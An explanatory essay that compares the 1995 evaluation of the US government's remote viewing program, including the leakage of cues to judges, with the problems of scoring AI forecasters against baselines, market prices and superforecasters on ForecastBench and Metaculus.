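# What the remote viewing evaluations teach about verifying claimed AI capabilities

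## The remote viewing program, its 1995 review and today's AI forecasters

Remote viewing is the claimed ability to describe a distant or hidden place, object or picture by mental means alone. From 1972 to 1995 the US government paid for research on it, and for most of that time also kept a small unit that tried to use it to answer questions from intelligence agencies. In 1995 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) commissioned an outside review. Two experts read the same experiments and agreed on most of the statistics, but reached opposite conclusions about whether anyone had shown that the ability exists.

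Their disagreement bears on the newer problem of checking claims about artificial intelligence (AI) systems that forecast events or advise people on decisions. In both cases, testers cannot observe the ability itself, so they compare a set of answers with a record of the truth, and an error in that procedure can easily look like skill.

### A session, from target to judging

The later experiments started from a pool of possible targets, such as 200 photographs from *National Geographic*. *From Séances to Science*, a set of lecture slides by Utts, describes the steps. The staff first sorted the pictures into small packs of dissimilar images. For each session, a random procedure picked a pack and then one picture from it as the target. The viewer, who tried to describe the target, sat in another room and spent about fifteen minutes talking and drawing. A monitor could ask the viewer questions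 but did not know the target either. Afterwards, the staff copied the drawings and notes and locked the originals away.

A blind judge, who does not know which picture is the target, then receives the viewer's response and five pictures: the target and four decoys. The judge ranks all five from 1 for the closest match to 5 for the worst. The session's score is the target's rank.

Utts (1995), in *An Assessment of the Evidence for Psychic Functioning*, explains why the design needs decoys. People do not draw at random, so nobody can work out how likely a given drawing is "by chance". The target has to be chosen at random instead. If no information about the target reaches the viewer or the judge, the target is equally likely to be ranked anywhere from first to fifth, whatever the viewer drew. Over many sessions, it should then rank first about one time in five, and its average rank should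 be close to 3.

An average well below 3 is evidence that information got through by some route. Researchers express the gap as an effect size: how far the average result lies from chance, in standard deviations of a single trial. Ranks spread evenly from 1 to 5 have a standard deviation of √2, so

effect size = (3 − average rank) / √2.

An average rank of 2.72 gives an effect size of 0.2, which social scientists conventionally call small. A rank of 1 every time gives the maximum, 1.4. The measure is coarse because a near-perfect drawing earns the same rank of 1 as a drawing just good enough to beat the decoys.

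*An Evaluation of the Remote Viewing Program* (1995), the American Institutes for Research's report on its outside review, describes the looser experiments of the 1970s. The target was typically a real location. A person called the "beacon" traveled there while the viewer tried to describe the surroundings, and a judge later compared the description with a list of sites.

### The laboratories and the intelligence unit

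The program began at Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a research laboratory in Menlo Park, California. *CIA-Initiated Remote Viewing Program at Stanford Research Institute* (Puthoff, 1996) is its founder's account. Puthoff was doing laser research at SRI in 1972 when the artist Ingo Swann wrote to him suggesting experiments in parapsychology, the study of claimed psychic powers. Puthoff invited Swann for a week in June and circulated a write-up of what he saw. Within weeks, two CIA officers visited and told him that Soviet spending on the subject worried the intelligence community. They ran some simple tests of their own, hiding objects in a box and asking Swann to describe them. In one trial, Swann reported something small, brown and irregular, like a leaf but alive, and the box held a live moth. The officers who questioned Swann had also hidden the objects, and Puthoff mentions no decoys,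 but the agency soon paid $49,909 for an eight-month pilot study.

Drummond's history thesis, *Mind Blown* (2025), places the remote viewing program in a wider Cold War pattern in which US agencies that believed the Soviet Union had secret research programs started their own. Drummond also argues that open doubt about psychic powers pushed the remote viewing researchers toward accepted scientific methods. The CIA's mind-control program, MK-ULTRA, faced no such pressure because agency officials assumed brainwashing was real.

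The CIA ended its program in 1977, but military agencies continued the work. Research at SRI ran until 1989 and then moved, under its director Edwin May, to Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a government contractor. Accounts differ on when the SAIC work began. Utts gives 1990, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had its SAIC contract running by July 1991, and *Evaluation of Program on Anomalous Mental Phenomena*, by the psychologist Hyman (1995), dates the work from 1992 to 1994. The review relied mainly on the ten experiments done at SAIC.

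Alongside the laboratory, a unit at Fort Meade, Maryland, took requests from intelligence agencies. Army intelligence set it up in 1978 under the code name GRILL FLAME, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *STAR GATE*. INSCOM's *CENTER LANE Approval History* (1984) records that Congress barred such work from the national foreign intelligence budget in September 1982, and that the Army command in charge continued it under a new name. The DIA took over the unit in 1985 and in 1991 renamed the project STAR GATE, a name now often used for the whole effort.

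Agencies sent their questions to the unit. Typically three viewers worked on each question separately, and the agency received a report of three or four pages. The unit received more than 200 such tasks between 1986 and late 1994. About 23 viewers served over the years, with no more than seven working full time at once. Nobody matched the viewers' answers against decoys. Starting in 1994, the program asked the agencies to rate the accuracy and value of the reports, and those ratings, along with interviews, became the main evidence on whether the unit was useful.

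The usual figure for the total cost is $20 million. The yearly sums in DIA's *Senate Armed Services Committee Congressionally Directed Action*, a reply to questions from Congress, add up to about $14.9 million for 1980 to 1995. Congress itself added the $2 million a year that the project received in 1991 and 1992. The project had loyal supporters in Congress, notably Senator Claiborne Pell and Representative Charles Rose.

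### The 1995 review

Remote viewing had already failed one official assessment in 1988, when a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on scientific questions, reported little or no support for its usefulness. May's team then designed new experiments to meet the committee's criticisms. No outside body had yet assessed them when Congress, in the defense appropriations bill for fiscal year 1995, directed that the program move from the DIA to the CIA and that the CIA conduct a retrospective review. The CIA had dropped this line of work eighteen years earlier and now had to decide what to do with it. In June 1995 it hired the American Institutes for Research (AIR), a private nonprofit organization with long experience in behavioral science.

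The CIA wanted separate answers on the program's scientific validity and its usefulness to the government. It also asked whether changes to the program might improve results and what strategy to follow in future. Separating the first two questions was sensible because an effect can be real but too faint or vague for an intelligence officer to act on.

AIR assembled six people. It chose Jessica Utts, a professor of statistics at the University of California, Davis, and Ray Hyman, a professor of psychology at the University of Oregon, to represent the two sides of the controversy. Michael Mumford and Andrew Rose, research-methods specialists on AIR's staff, had no background in parapsychology. Lincoln Moses, an emeritus statistician from Stanford, advised on statistical points, and AIR's president, David Goslin, coordinated the review.

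Several of them had been involved with the subject before. UC Davis' press release *'Psychic Spying' Research Produces Credible Evidence* disclosed at the time that Utts had worked on the SRI project in 1987 and 1988 and had written papers with the director of the SAIC laboratory. Hyman had served on the National Research Council committee whose verdict the new experiments were meant to overturn, and Goslin had directed that earlier review overall. AIR aimed to balance people with known positions, with its own two methodologists serving as neutral members.

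The material came to roughly 80 publications, and May supplied a list of the studies he considered strongest. AIR put four questions to Utts and Hyman:

- Was there a statistically significant effect?
- Could one attribute it to a paranormal phenomenon?
- What mechanisms might explain it, and what conditions limited it?
- What did the findings imply about possible applications?

The two reviewers wrote independent reports, exchanged them, and discussed their differences with the panel in conference calls. AIR had asked them to consider only the government's program, but Utts included work from other laboratories, arguing that science depends on replication.

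Utts concluded that psychic functioning "has been well established" by the standards of any other area of science. She saw little point in further experiments to prove that it exists and recommended studying how it works.

Hyman accepted that chance did not explain the results. But he argued that they did not show that a psychic ability had caused them, because no theory explained them and no one had independently replicated the SAIC experiments.

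Utts and Hyman both thought the SAIC effects were too large and too consistent to be flukes, and both judged those experiments free of the weaknesses that had spoiled the early SRI work. They also agreed that new judges, blind to the targets, should score the SAIC sessions again. AIR sided with Hyman on what the experiments had demonstrated and advised against further use of remote viewing in intelligence work. The CIA released the report on November 28, 1995, and the program ended.

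### AI forecasters and their scores

An AI forecaster is an AI system that gives probabilities for future events. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes such a system as usually a leading language model inside a harness, which is the set of prompts, tools and code that guide the model through a long research process. One of the strongest comes from the company Cassi AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* outlines how it works. The software splits a question into sub-questions and search queries, retrieves current material, and filters it for relevance. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning to produce the final number.

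The human benchmark for AI forecasters is the superforecaster, a person with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The idea grew out of work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recounts how Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, and wondered what "expert" could mean in that case. The best AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters on standard questions.

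People mostly want forecasts so they can act on them. Decision support is advice or analysis from a system that a person uses in making a decision, and its simplest form is a bare probability. Some systems also give their reasoning. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists AI probabilities beside those of human experts and prints the written reasoning of three AI forecasters, so readers can weigh the argument as well as the number. Someone making a decision often needs a conditional forecast, such as how a party's victory would change the odds of a stock market crash. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists answering such questions among the field's open problems.

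The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is a common measure of forecast accuracy. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A lower score is better.

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a bill will pass and a 30% chance that a strike will begin. The bill passes and there is no strike. The first forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the second (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, for an average of 0.065. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so someone who said 95% to both questions would get 0.0025 on the bill and 0.9025 on the strike, an average of about 0.45. The best model in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) scored 0.134 on 1,499 questions about real events.

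A Brier score means little unless one knows when the forecaster answered. In a live test, the tester records forecasts before the outcomes exist, waits for each question's resolution (the ruling, under stated rules, on how it turned out), and then computes the score. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call this the gold standard in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, but it can take months or years, which is too slow for comparing new models as they appear. Researchers therefore often run a backtest, in which they pick a past date, try to limit the forecaster to information from before it, and ask about events that have happened since. A backtest gives a score immediately, but the score is reliable only if the limit works. A model whose training text runs past the chosen date may already know the answers.

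ForecastBench is the Forecasting Research Institute's public benchmark. Epoch AI notes that its questions concern events whose outcomes nobody yet knows, so the answers cannot be in a model's training data. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out a drawback, which is that every question expires when it resolves.

### How far the comparison holds

Some remote viewing experiments had the same structure as a live test of an AI forecaster. In what parapsychologists call precognition, the viewer describes a target whose identity nobody will know until later, and Utts reported that this "appears to work quite well". The comparison is fair because a low average rank and a low Brier score could each result from real ability, leaked information, luck over too few trials, or lenient judging or resolution. The score alone can't distinguish these explanations, so one has to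 examine how the tester ran the test.

The comparison between remote viewing and AI forecasting is limited mainly because only remote viewing would require an unknown mechanism. There is no accepted explanation of how a viewer could describe a hidden photograph, and the American Institutes for Research found that two decades of work had not identified one. A language model can forecast without any new science, using polls, schedules and the frequency of similar past events much as a human analyst does. So a faulty test of an AI forecaster will usually exaggerate an ability that does exist, whereas a faulty remote viewing test could have produced the entire effect. It is therefore reasonable to demand much stronger evidence for remote viewing.

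The mechanism also changes what counts as cheating. In a remote viewing trial, any information about the target that reaches the viewer by ordinary means is leakage and ruins the trial. An AI forecaster is supposed to use as much ordinary information as possible, so in a backtest only material from after the chosen date counts as leakage. Keeping that material out is harder than keeping a viewer behind a closed door.

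The remote viewing researchers drew the target at random from five pictures, so they knew exactly what score to expect from a person with no ability. Testing AI forecasters is harder in this respect because events such as elections and strikes are not drawn at random, and the Brier score of 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50% is a very low bar.

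## Setting the baseline a forecaster has to beat

Remote viewing tests have an exact chance baseline because the target is drawn at random. Testers of AI forecasters have to use a substitute, such as a fixed guess, a market price or a group of people. The same system can look skilled against one substitute and useless against another. Much of the 2026 argument over whether AI has caught up with the best human forecasters depends on which one testers choose.

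### The exact baseline in remote viewing

Utts gives formulas that work for any number of candidates, N. If no information gets through, the target's rank is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to N, which gives

mean rank = (N + 1) / 2 and variance = (N² − 1) / 12.

With five candidates, the mean rank is 3 and the variance is 2, because the squared distances of the ranks from 3 (4, 1, 0, 1 and 4) average 2. The √2 in the effect-size formula is the square root of this variance.

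The design also cancels out a viewer's general knowledge of the photographs in the pool. Experienced viewers usually saw the right answer after each session, so they learned what sort of photographs to expect. Utts points out that this didn't help them, because the decoys came from the same pool. If a viewer draws a waterfall every time and a pack contains one waterfall, that picture is the target only one time in five.

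To judge a whole series of trials, one needs to know how far the average rank tends to stray from 3 by luck. For n trials, the average has a standard deviation of √2/√n, which statisticians call the standard error. Z is the number of standard errors between the result and chance:

Z = (3 − mean rank) / (√2/√n) = effect size × √n.

Z converts into a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if p is 0.05 or less.

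In SAIC's Experiment One, five experienced viewers each completed 40 trials, half with photographs as targets and half with short video clips. They worked from home and faxed in their drawings, which could have allowed leakage. The effect size was 0.124. Multiplying by √2 gives 0.175, so the average rank was about 2.82 instead of the 3 expected by chance. With 200 trials, the standard error of the average rank is 0.1, so Z is about 1.75 and p is about 0.04, meaning that luck alone would do at least this well in roughly one such experiment out of 25.

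That is a weak result. On average, the target ranked less than a fifth of a place higher on the judge's list than chance would predict. Utts's p-values also cover only results in the hoped-for direction, and including equally large results in the opposite direction would double this one to 0.08. The 95% range for the effect size runs from about −0.01 to 0.26. The effect size was 0.248 for the photographs and exactly zero for the video clips.

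Six of the ten SAIC experiments involved remote viewing. The effect sizes and p-values below are Utts's, and Z follows from the formula.

| Experiment | Conditions | Trials | Effect size | Z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Photographs and video clips, viewers at home | 200 | 0.124 | 1.75 | 0.040 |
| 4 | Attempt to send coded messages | 40 | −0.067 | −0.42 | 0.664 |
| 5 | Three novice viewers | 24 | 0.088 | 0.43 | 0.333 |
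| 6 | Viewing during lucid dreams | 21 | 0.368 | 1.69 | 0.046 |
| 9 | Viewing alongside brain-wave recording | 70 | 0.303 | 2.54 | 0.006 |
| 10 | Photographs and new video clips, in the laboratory | 90 | 0.550 | 5.22 | 0.00000009 |

In Experiment 4 the judge had only four candidates to rank, so the mean rank expected by chance was 2.5 and the variance 1.25. Expressing results as effect sizes makes that experiment comparable with the rest.

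The six experiments total 445 trials, although Utts's summary table lists 455. The larger figure is probably a slip, because her overall effect size of 0.23 is correct only with 445. Together, the experiments give a Z of about 4.9, which chance would produce less than once in a million times. Experiment 10 has a fifth of the trials but accounts for nearly half of the total effect. Without it, the average effect size drops to 0.15 and Z to about 2.8, which chance would still rarely produce.

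The baseline worked as a test of whether information had reached the viewer, but it could not show whether that information came from a psychic impression or a careless remark by a member of staff.

The program's intelligence work had no random draw of targets. In one early case, SRI gave a viewer the coordinates of a Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, and the viewer drew a large crane that was there. A government official who reviewed the session concluded that the viewer must have either seen the crane by remote viewing or learned of it from someone who knew the site, but still judged the session a failure because the wrong details far outweighed the crane. Without decoys, nobody could say how many correct details a good guesser would have produced.

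### Substitutes for a chance baseline

AI forecasters are easier to score than that viewer, since each forecast is a number and each event either happens or doesn't. But nobody picks the events at random. Harford contrasts the question of whether Scotland will declare independence by the end of October with the question of whether Vladimir Putin will be president of Russia at the end of 2030. Anyone who follows the news can answer "almost certainly not" to the first and get a nearly perfect Brier score. An average score therefore depends on the mix of questions as well as on the forecaster, whereas a random guess in a remote viewing trial with five candidates always has a one-in-five chance of being right.

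The crudest substitute is to answer 50% to everything. In March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) began reporting ForecastBench results on a scale built around it, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* describes. This Brier Index is 50 for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect foresight:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

A slightly better substitute is the base rate, meaning how often events of a given kind happen. On Metaculus, a large forecasting website, about 70% of yes-or-no questions resolve No. Someone who knows only this and answers 30% every time can expect a Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, or 54 on the index. Using a separate base rate for each type of question, such as how often a share price rises over a month, does better still, and it takes research but little judgment about the particular case.

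Human forecasters are a harder baseline to beat than the 50% rule. Harford reports that members of the public average 62.8 on ForecastBench and superforecasters 68.9. The best specialized AI systems score 68.8, and language models with no special tuning score just over 61. An untuned model therefore looks clearly skilled compared with the 50% rule, but slightly worse than the average member of the public. Even superforecasters are far from 100. A forecaster who gave a 68.9% chance to every event that happened, and 31.1% to every event that didn't, would get the same score as they do.

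Unlike a formula, a human baseline depends on which people the tester recruited, how much time they had, and whether they could talk to each other and revise their answers. A tester can unintentionally make an AI system look better by choosing tired or isolated people.

The remaining substitute is the price on a prediction market, where people bet on events. If a contract costs 36 cents and pays $1 when an event happens, traders are in effect giving that event a 36% chance. These prices are usually accurate and free to look up, so a forecaster that can't beat them adds little on any question that already has a market. A forecaster can also copy them very easily.

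### How copying a price can pass for skill

Half of the 500 questions in each ForecastBench round are "market questions" from Metaculus, the prediction markets Manifold and Polymarket, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. FRI automatically generates the other half, the "dataset questions", from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. FRI builds each round ten days before the forecasts are due, when it records the current price or crowd forecast for each market question and gives it to the forecasters.

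A forecast that repeats the market price reflects the judgment of everyone who traded. FRI runs its own basic models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. Dominus (2026) compared these runs in *The Copier Line* and found that on market questions the models typically scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Anyone who saw only the second score would think the models were competent forecasters. But submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' changes to it made the forecasts worse.

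This matters most for questions without a market. A company asking whether its supplier will miss a deadline has no market price to give the system. If the 68.1 came from copying, the company should expect something closer to 51.5.

Copying is hard to detect from the forecasts alone, because two good forecasters will often agree. Dominus found that one anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard came within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of its forecasts. That is suspicious, but Dominus notes that resembling a price does not prove copying. Testing the same system again with the price hidden would settle the question. FRI has runs with and without the price only for its own models, and outside teams do not publish what their systems saw.

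FRI's scoring guards against rewarding forecasters who copy the market. For each market question, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, so a forecaster who matches the market gets zero. It then adds the market's average Brier score over all questions and converts the result to the index. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on questions where the market scored 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. Adding the overall market average of 0.0769 gives 0.0596, which is 75.6 on the index. A forecaster who copied the market would have a difference near zero, but the published index doesn't show which score corresponds to a difference of zero.

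### The dispute over parity on ForecastBench

Superforecasters still outperformed every model in October 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). AI systems matched them on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, the institute announced that several systems had "likely reached parity" overall. It found no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and entries from Cassi AI, xAI or Google DeepMind.

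Assuming equal accuracy, the p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also became the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. FRI considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often depend on one-off events and can't be answered by looking up data alone. FRI cautioned that it had last collected superforecasts in 2024, that its adjustment for the different questions was growing less reliable, and that the margins of error supported parity more than an AI lead.

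Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* attacked the announcement the same month. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, so it loses business if clients believe software is as good. FRI has an interest too, since it runs the benchmark and gains attention when results make news. But its president is Tetlock, so it is unlikely to be hostile to superforecasters.

Good Judgment objected mainly to the human sample. The superforecasters had answered in July 2024, working largely alone and updating their answers very little, while the AI systems kept improving. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts, and Good Judgment cites randomized trials in which teams beat individuals.

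The objection is sound but somewhat overstated. FRI uses the median of 39 superforecasters, which gives some of the benefit of a group. AI systems also submit only one forecast per market question. Still, no statistical adjustment can show what the same people would have forecast after a discussion.

Good Judgment also complained about the questions. FRI's examples of market questions included whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Both can be resolved from sports databases or climate records, so they are more like dataset questions than like clients' questions about unfamiliar political risks. This doesn't undermine the finding of parity on the questions FRI asked, but it limits how far that finding applies to other kinds of questions.

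Good Judgment also objected that the July announcement didn't mention evidence of copying. FRI had itself reported that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. Good Judgment also pointed to a *Financial Times* backtest on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system in that test only matched the market, and according to its written reasoning for one meeting, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

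Good Judgment adds that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for example, they kept their forecast of a rate cut at 100% while the market's estimate was in the low 90s, and the Federal Reserve cut rates. The claim of consistent success deserves some caution, because the Fed decides on rates eight times a year and the backtest therefore covered little more than a dozen decisions. A bold forecast that comes true also shows little by itself.

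In August, Dominus tested the copying objection on 423,396 resolved market forecasts and published the code. Dominus writes under a single name and gives no affiliation. The results on the Brier Index for market questions were as follows.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50 |
| FRI's basic models, without the price | 51.5 |
| FRI's basic models, with the price | 68.1 |
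| Copying the price shown to forecasters | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median, 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best entry | 76.6 |

Three-quarters of the entries on the public leaderboard score no better than copying the price they were shown. Cassi's entry beats even the newer price by more than four points, so simple copying does not explain its position. It may have found better prices for the same events elsewhere, which would fit Good Judgment's suspicion that top systems are "aggregating market prices with extra steps". The superforecasters also had the price, and some referred to it in their written reasoning.

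Dominus's headline finding is harsher. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. FRI's scoring uses the market price on the day forecasts are due, although Dominus describes the entries as losing to the price "they were handed". The due-date price is ten days newer and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843, so some entries that failed the test may have improved on the price they received.

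Cassi and the superforecasters each beat the newer price when tested on their own, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that leaving these p-values uncorrected is fair because other people had singled out both before the analysis, so they were not chosen from the 527 for their good results.

The reanalysis also showed that scores from different dates are not comparable. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The score fell because the market's forecasts were less accurate on the newer questions, which raised the average that FRI adds back.

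The difference in question sets mattered little. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, all from a single round, while AI entries had answered up to 3,076 others. Dominus estimated that correcting for the difference in difficulty would move the superforecasters' average slightly in their favor, from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

FRI replied to Dominus on one point, saying that the price on the due date is the right standard for systems in its main tournament because they can use search tools. That standard is reasonable for ranking systems against each other. The score for pure copying, which Dominus recommends that FRI publish, would be more useful to a buyer who wants to know what a system adds. FRI has also promised a new round of superforecasts for fall 2026, which would address Good Judgment's complaint about the age of the sample. Good Judgment's other complaint, that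 participants worked alone, will still apply if they do so again in the new round.

### Results from Metaculus

Metaculus runs contests in which people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season, so comparing them requires no extrapolation from 2024. One is the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament of about fifty questions. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third. Alexander called this a statistical dead heat, given how much luck such contests involve.

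On August 20, an AI called laertes led the summer Cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). In September, the Hindustan Times reported that an AI had won the Cup for the first time (*Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). The fall Cup runs until January 1, 2027.

De Neufville works with Preseen and so has a reason to play up these results, but he describes them as closer to exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests. With hundreds of entrants, winning depends partly on luck.

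FutureEval, Metaculus's contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots, is more controlled. Metaculus picks the bots by their results on questions that the professionals don't answer, so a bot can't earn a place through luck on the questions used in the contest. The professionals make current forecasts and can discuss them with each other, and Metaculus hides those forecasts so the bots can't copy them. This removes the two main complaints about ForecastBench. But Metaculus (2026) lists its Pro Forecasters among the services it offers, so it has some commercial interest in their doing well.

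Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* on December 1 that the professionals beat the bots by an average of 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. The score for each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the professionals' probability for the actual outcome to the bots' probability. A gap of 0.26 points is tiny, equivalent to the professionals giving the outcome about 50.1% when the bots gave it 50%.

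The bots trailed the professionals by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. The 20-point gap is equivalent to giving 41% where the professionals gave 50%. By spring 2026 the bots trailed by only 1.25. Good Judgment's reply to FRI in July cited Metaculus as saying that its professionals led "by a large margin", but the two 2026 rounds have made that claim out of date.

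The best individual forecasters are still human. Professionals took nine of the top ten places in the spring round, but in the summer only four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Adding more bots made the AI team worse, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12.1 points.

### Why a small gap does not prove equality

Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap. That is the probability that chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points if the two teams were equally good, not the probability that they are equally good. A high p-value can mean that there is no real difference or that the test was too small to detect one. This also applies to the p-value of 0.41 that FRI reported for Cassi.

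Utts uses an imaginary method for having boys to show that p-values depend on sample size. If 70 of 100 births are boys, against the usual 51%, the p-value is 0.0001. If 7 of 10 are boys, the proportion is the same but the p-value is 0.19. A reader who looked only at significance would conclude that the second trial contradicted the first. SAIC's Experiment 5 had 24 trials, and the 95% range for its effect size runs from about −0.31 to 0.49, so the result is compatible with no effect and with nearly a medium one.

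Fewer questions and noisier scores both raise the p-value, so if failing to find a difference counts as parity, parity is easiest to declare with a bad test. It is better to look at the range of differences consistent with the data.

For the summer contest, a gap of 0.26 points with a p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The 95% range runs from the professionals leading by about 6.6 points to the bots leading by about 6.1. The result rules out anything like the 20-point deficit of 2025, which is strong evidence that the bots have nearly caught up, but it can't show which team is better. Alexander wrote in November that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" top human performance on traditional questions. The evidence supports "equal" much more strongly than "beat".

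A tester who wants to show equality should decide beforehand how large a gap would matter, and claim parity only if the whole range fits within that limit. If the smallest gap that mattered were 10 points (the difference between giving the eventual outcome a 45% chance and a 50% chance), the summer bots would have passed. If it were 5 points, Metaculus would have needed more questions to tell whether they passed.

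## How the answer leaked in remote viewing experiments

Finding out how a target's identity could have reached the viewer or the judge requires tracing everyone who knew it and everything they handled. Most of the leaks that critics identified in remote viewing experiments reached the judge, not the viewer. A judge who can work out the target from a stray remark or a smudge on the page will produce a good score no matter what the viewer drew.

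### Cues in the SRI transcripts

Puthoff ran the best-known SRI experiments with another physicist, Russell Targ. The beacon went to a site in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the viewer described it into a tape recorder for about half an hour. In *Perceptual Augmentation Techniques* (1975), Puthoff and Targ assured their sponsor that they had taken measures against leakage "at all times" and that blind judging was independent of the researchers.

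Two series of nine trials each drew most of the attention, one with a viewer named Pat Price and the other with Hella Hammid. After each trial, the experimenters took the viewer to see the site. At the end of each series, a judge visited the sites and ranked the transcripts at each one.

The staff picked sites at random from a list of 100 and, as Utts notes, never used one twice. Any mention of an earlier target was therefore a clue. If a viewer refers to the swimming pool they saw yesterday, the judge can rule out the pool as today's target, which makes every other site more likely.

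Hyman pointed out in 1979 that viewers could also have gained an advantage by not describing places they had already visited. The SRI team replied that the list contained too many similar places for this to help much. Palmer, a parapsychologist, found that reply plausible in *An Evaluative Report on the Current Status of Parapsychology* (1986), a review for the US Army, but wanted more precise information.

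David Marks, a psychologist at the University of Otago in New Zealand, and Richard Kammann tried to repeat the experiments. *Information transmission in remote viewing experiments* (Marks and Kammann, 1978), published in *Nature*, reported that their judges could not match transcripts to sites. Puthoff and Targ refused to release their own transcripts, but their main judge, Arthur Hastings, lent Marks all nine from the Price series and showed him six of Hammid's.

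*Remote Viewing Revisited* (Marks, 1982) reports that the transcripts contained dates, times and remarks about earlier sessions as well as the viewers' descriptions. In one of Price's transcripts, Targ encouraged him with "Nothing like having 3 successes behind you", from which a judge could infer that this was probably the fourth trial.

Knowing the order of the transcripts helps only a judge who also knows the order of the targets. For the Price series, SRI had given Hastings the list of sites in the order the experimenters used them. Puthoff denied this in a letter to Marks in July 1978, but in August 1980 he conceded it and called it an error.

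Marks and Kammann tested whether the cues alone were enough to match transcripts to targets. They gave eight judges the list of Price's targets in the correct order, along with transcripts cut down to only the cues. None of the judges visited a site or read any of Price's descriptions. All eight did far better than chance, and Marks reports that the judges in New Zealand, 12,000 kilometers from the sites, were as accurate as Hastings.

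The Hammid series was less clear-cut. Hastings told Marks that he had received three sets of information about the targets. The first was the main list, which SRI had put in random order. The second was a set of pages, one for each site, whose order had a correlation of 0.83 with the order in which the sites were used. Three of the nine pages were in the right position, and none was more than three places off. The third was a map of the sites.

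Marks counted 24 cues in the six Hammid transcripts he had seen. He gave three new judges only these cues, the target lists and the map. A perfect total of ranks for six transcripts is 6, and chance would give about 21. The new judges scored 10, 8 and 8, and the SRI judge had scored 9 on the same transcripts.

One of the new judges reported sorting the transcripts into three pairs by their dates and the experimenters' names. In one transcript, Hammid complained that Targ had said "I'll see you in church" on leaving, so the judge assigned that transcript to the church and the other in its pair to the merry-go-round. Another transcript mentioned a pumpkin field that Hammid had already seen, so the judge concluded that an earlier pair belonged to the pumpkin patch and the railroad bridge, which were close together on the map. The judge swapped the church and merry-go-round transcripts but matched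 all the others correctly.

Six transcripts can be matched to six sites in 720 ways, but only eight remain once the judge knows which pair of transcripts belongs to which pair of sites. Someone who then tossed a coin within each pair would average a rank total of 9, the same total the SRI judge scored.

Palmer found this success odd because the judge had correctly assumed that the experimenters visited neighboring sites one after the other. A random draw from sites spread over a wide area would not usually produce that pattern. Either the judge was lucky or SRI had not followed its published procedure.

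These tests show that a judge could have matched the original scores without any help from the viewer, although they don't show that Hastings used the cues. But a score that can be achieved without the ability isn't evidence for it, so Palmer regarded the original judging of both series as invalid.

Marks also found cues, though fewer, in a successful experiment by Brenda Dunne and John Bisaha in Chicago. Two transcripts that judges correctly matched with each other both carried the date 5/9. The judges worked from photographs of the sites, and someone chose each photograph after the viewer had described the site. A person who had read the description could have unintentionally picked the view that fitted it best.

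### Rejudging with the cues removed

The cues could have produced the scores, but the descriptions might still have been good enough to match to the sites without them. Marks and Kammann removed the cues and asked two research psychologists to match the transcripts again, this time visiting the sites. They used only five of Price's nine trials, because details of the other four had appeared in print. Both judges scored close to chance.

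Charles Tart, a psychologist at the University of California, Davis, then organized a rival test. Puthoff and Targ reported it in *Information Transmission in Remote Viewing Experiments* (1979), which they submitted to *Nature* with a letter from Tart. Tart first gave two candidates a practice set of five transcripts from another SRI series. One matched all five and became the judge, while the other matched one and dropped out. Tart removed every phrase from the Price transcripts that might hint at their order, and shuffled the transcripts and the sites separately. The judge visited each site and rated all nine transcripts against it from 0 to 100.

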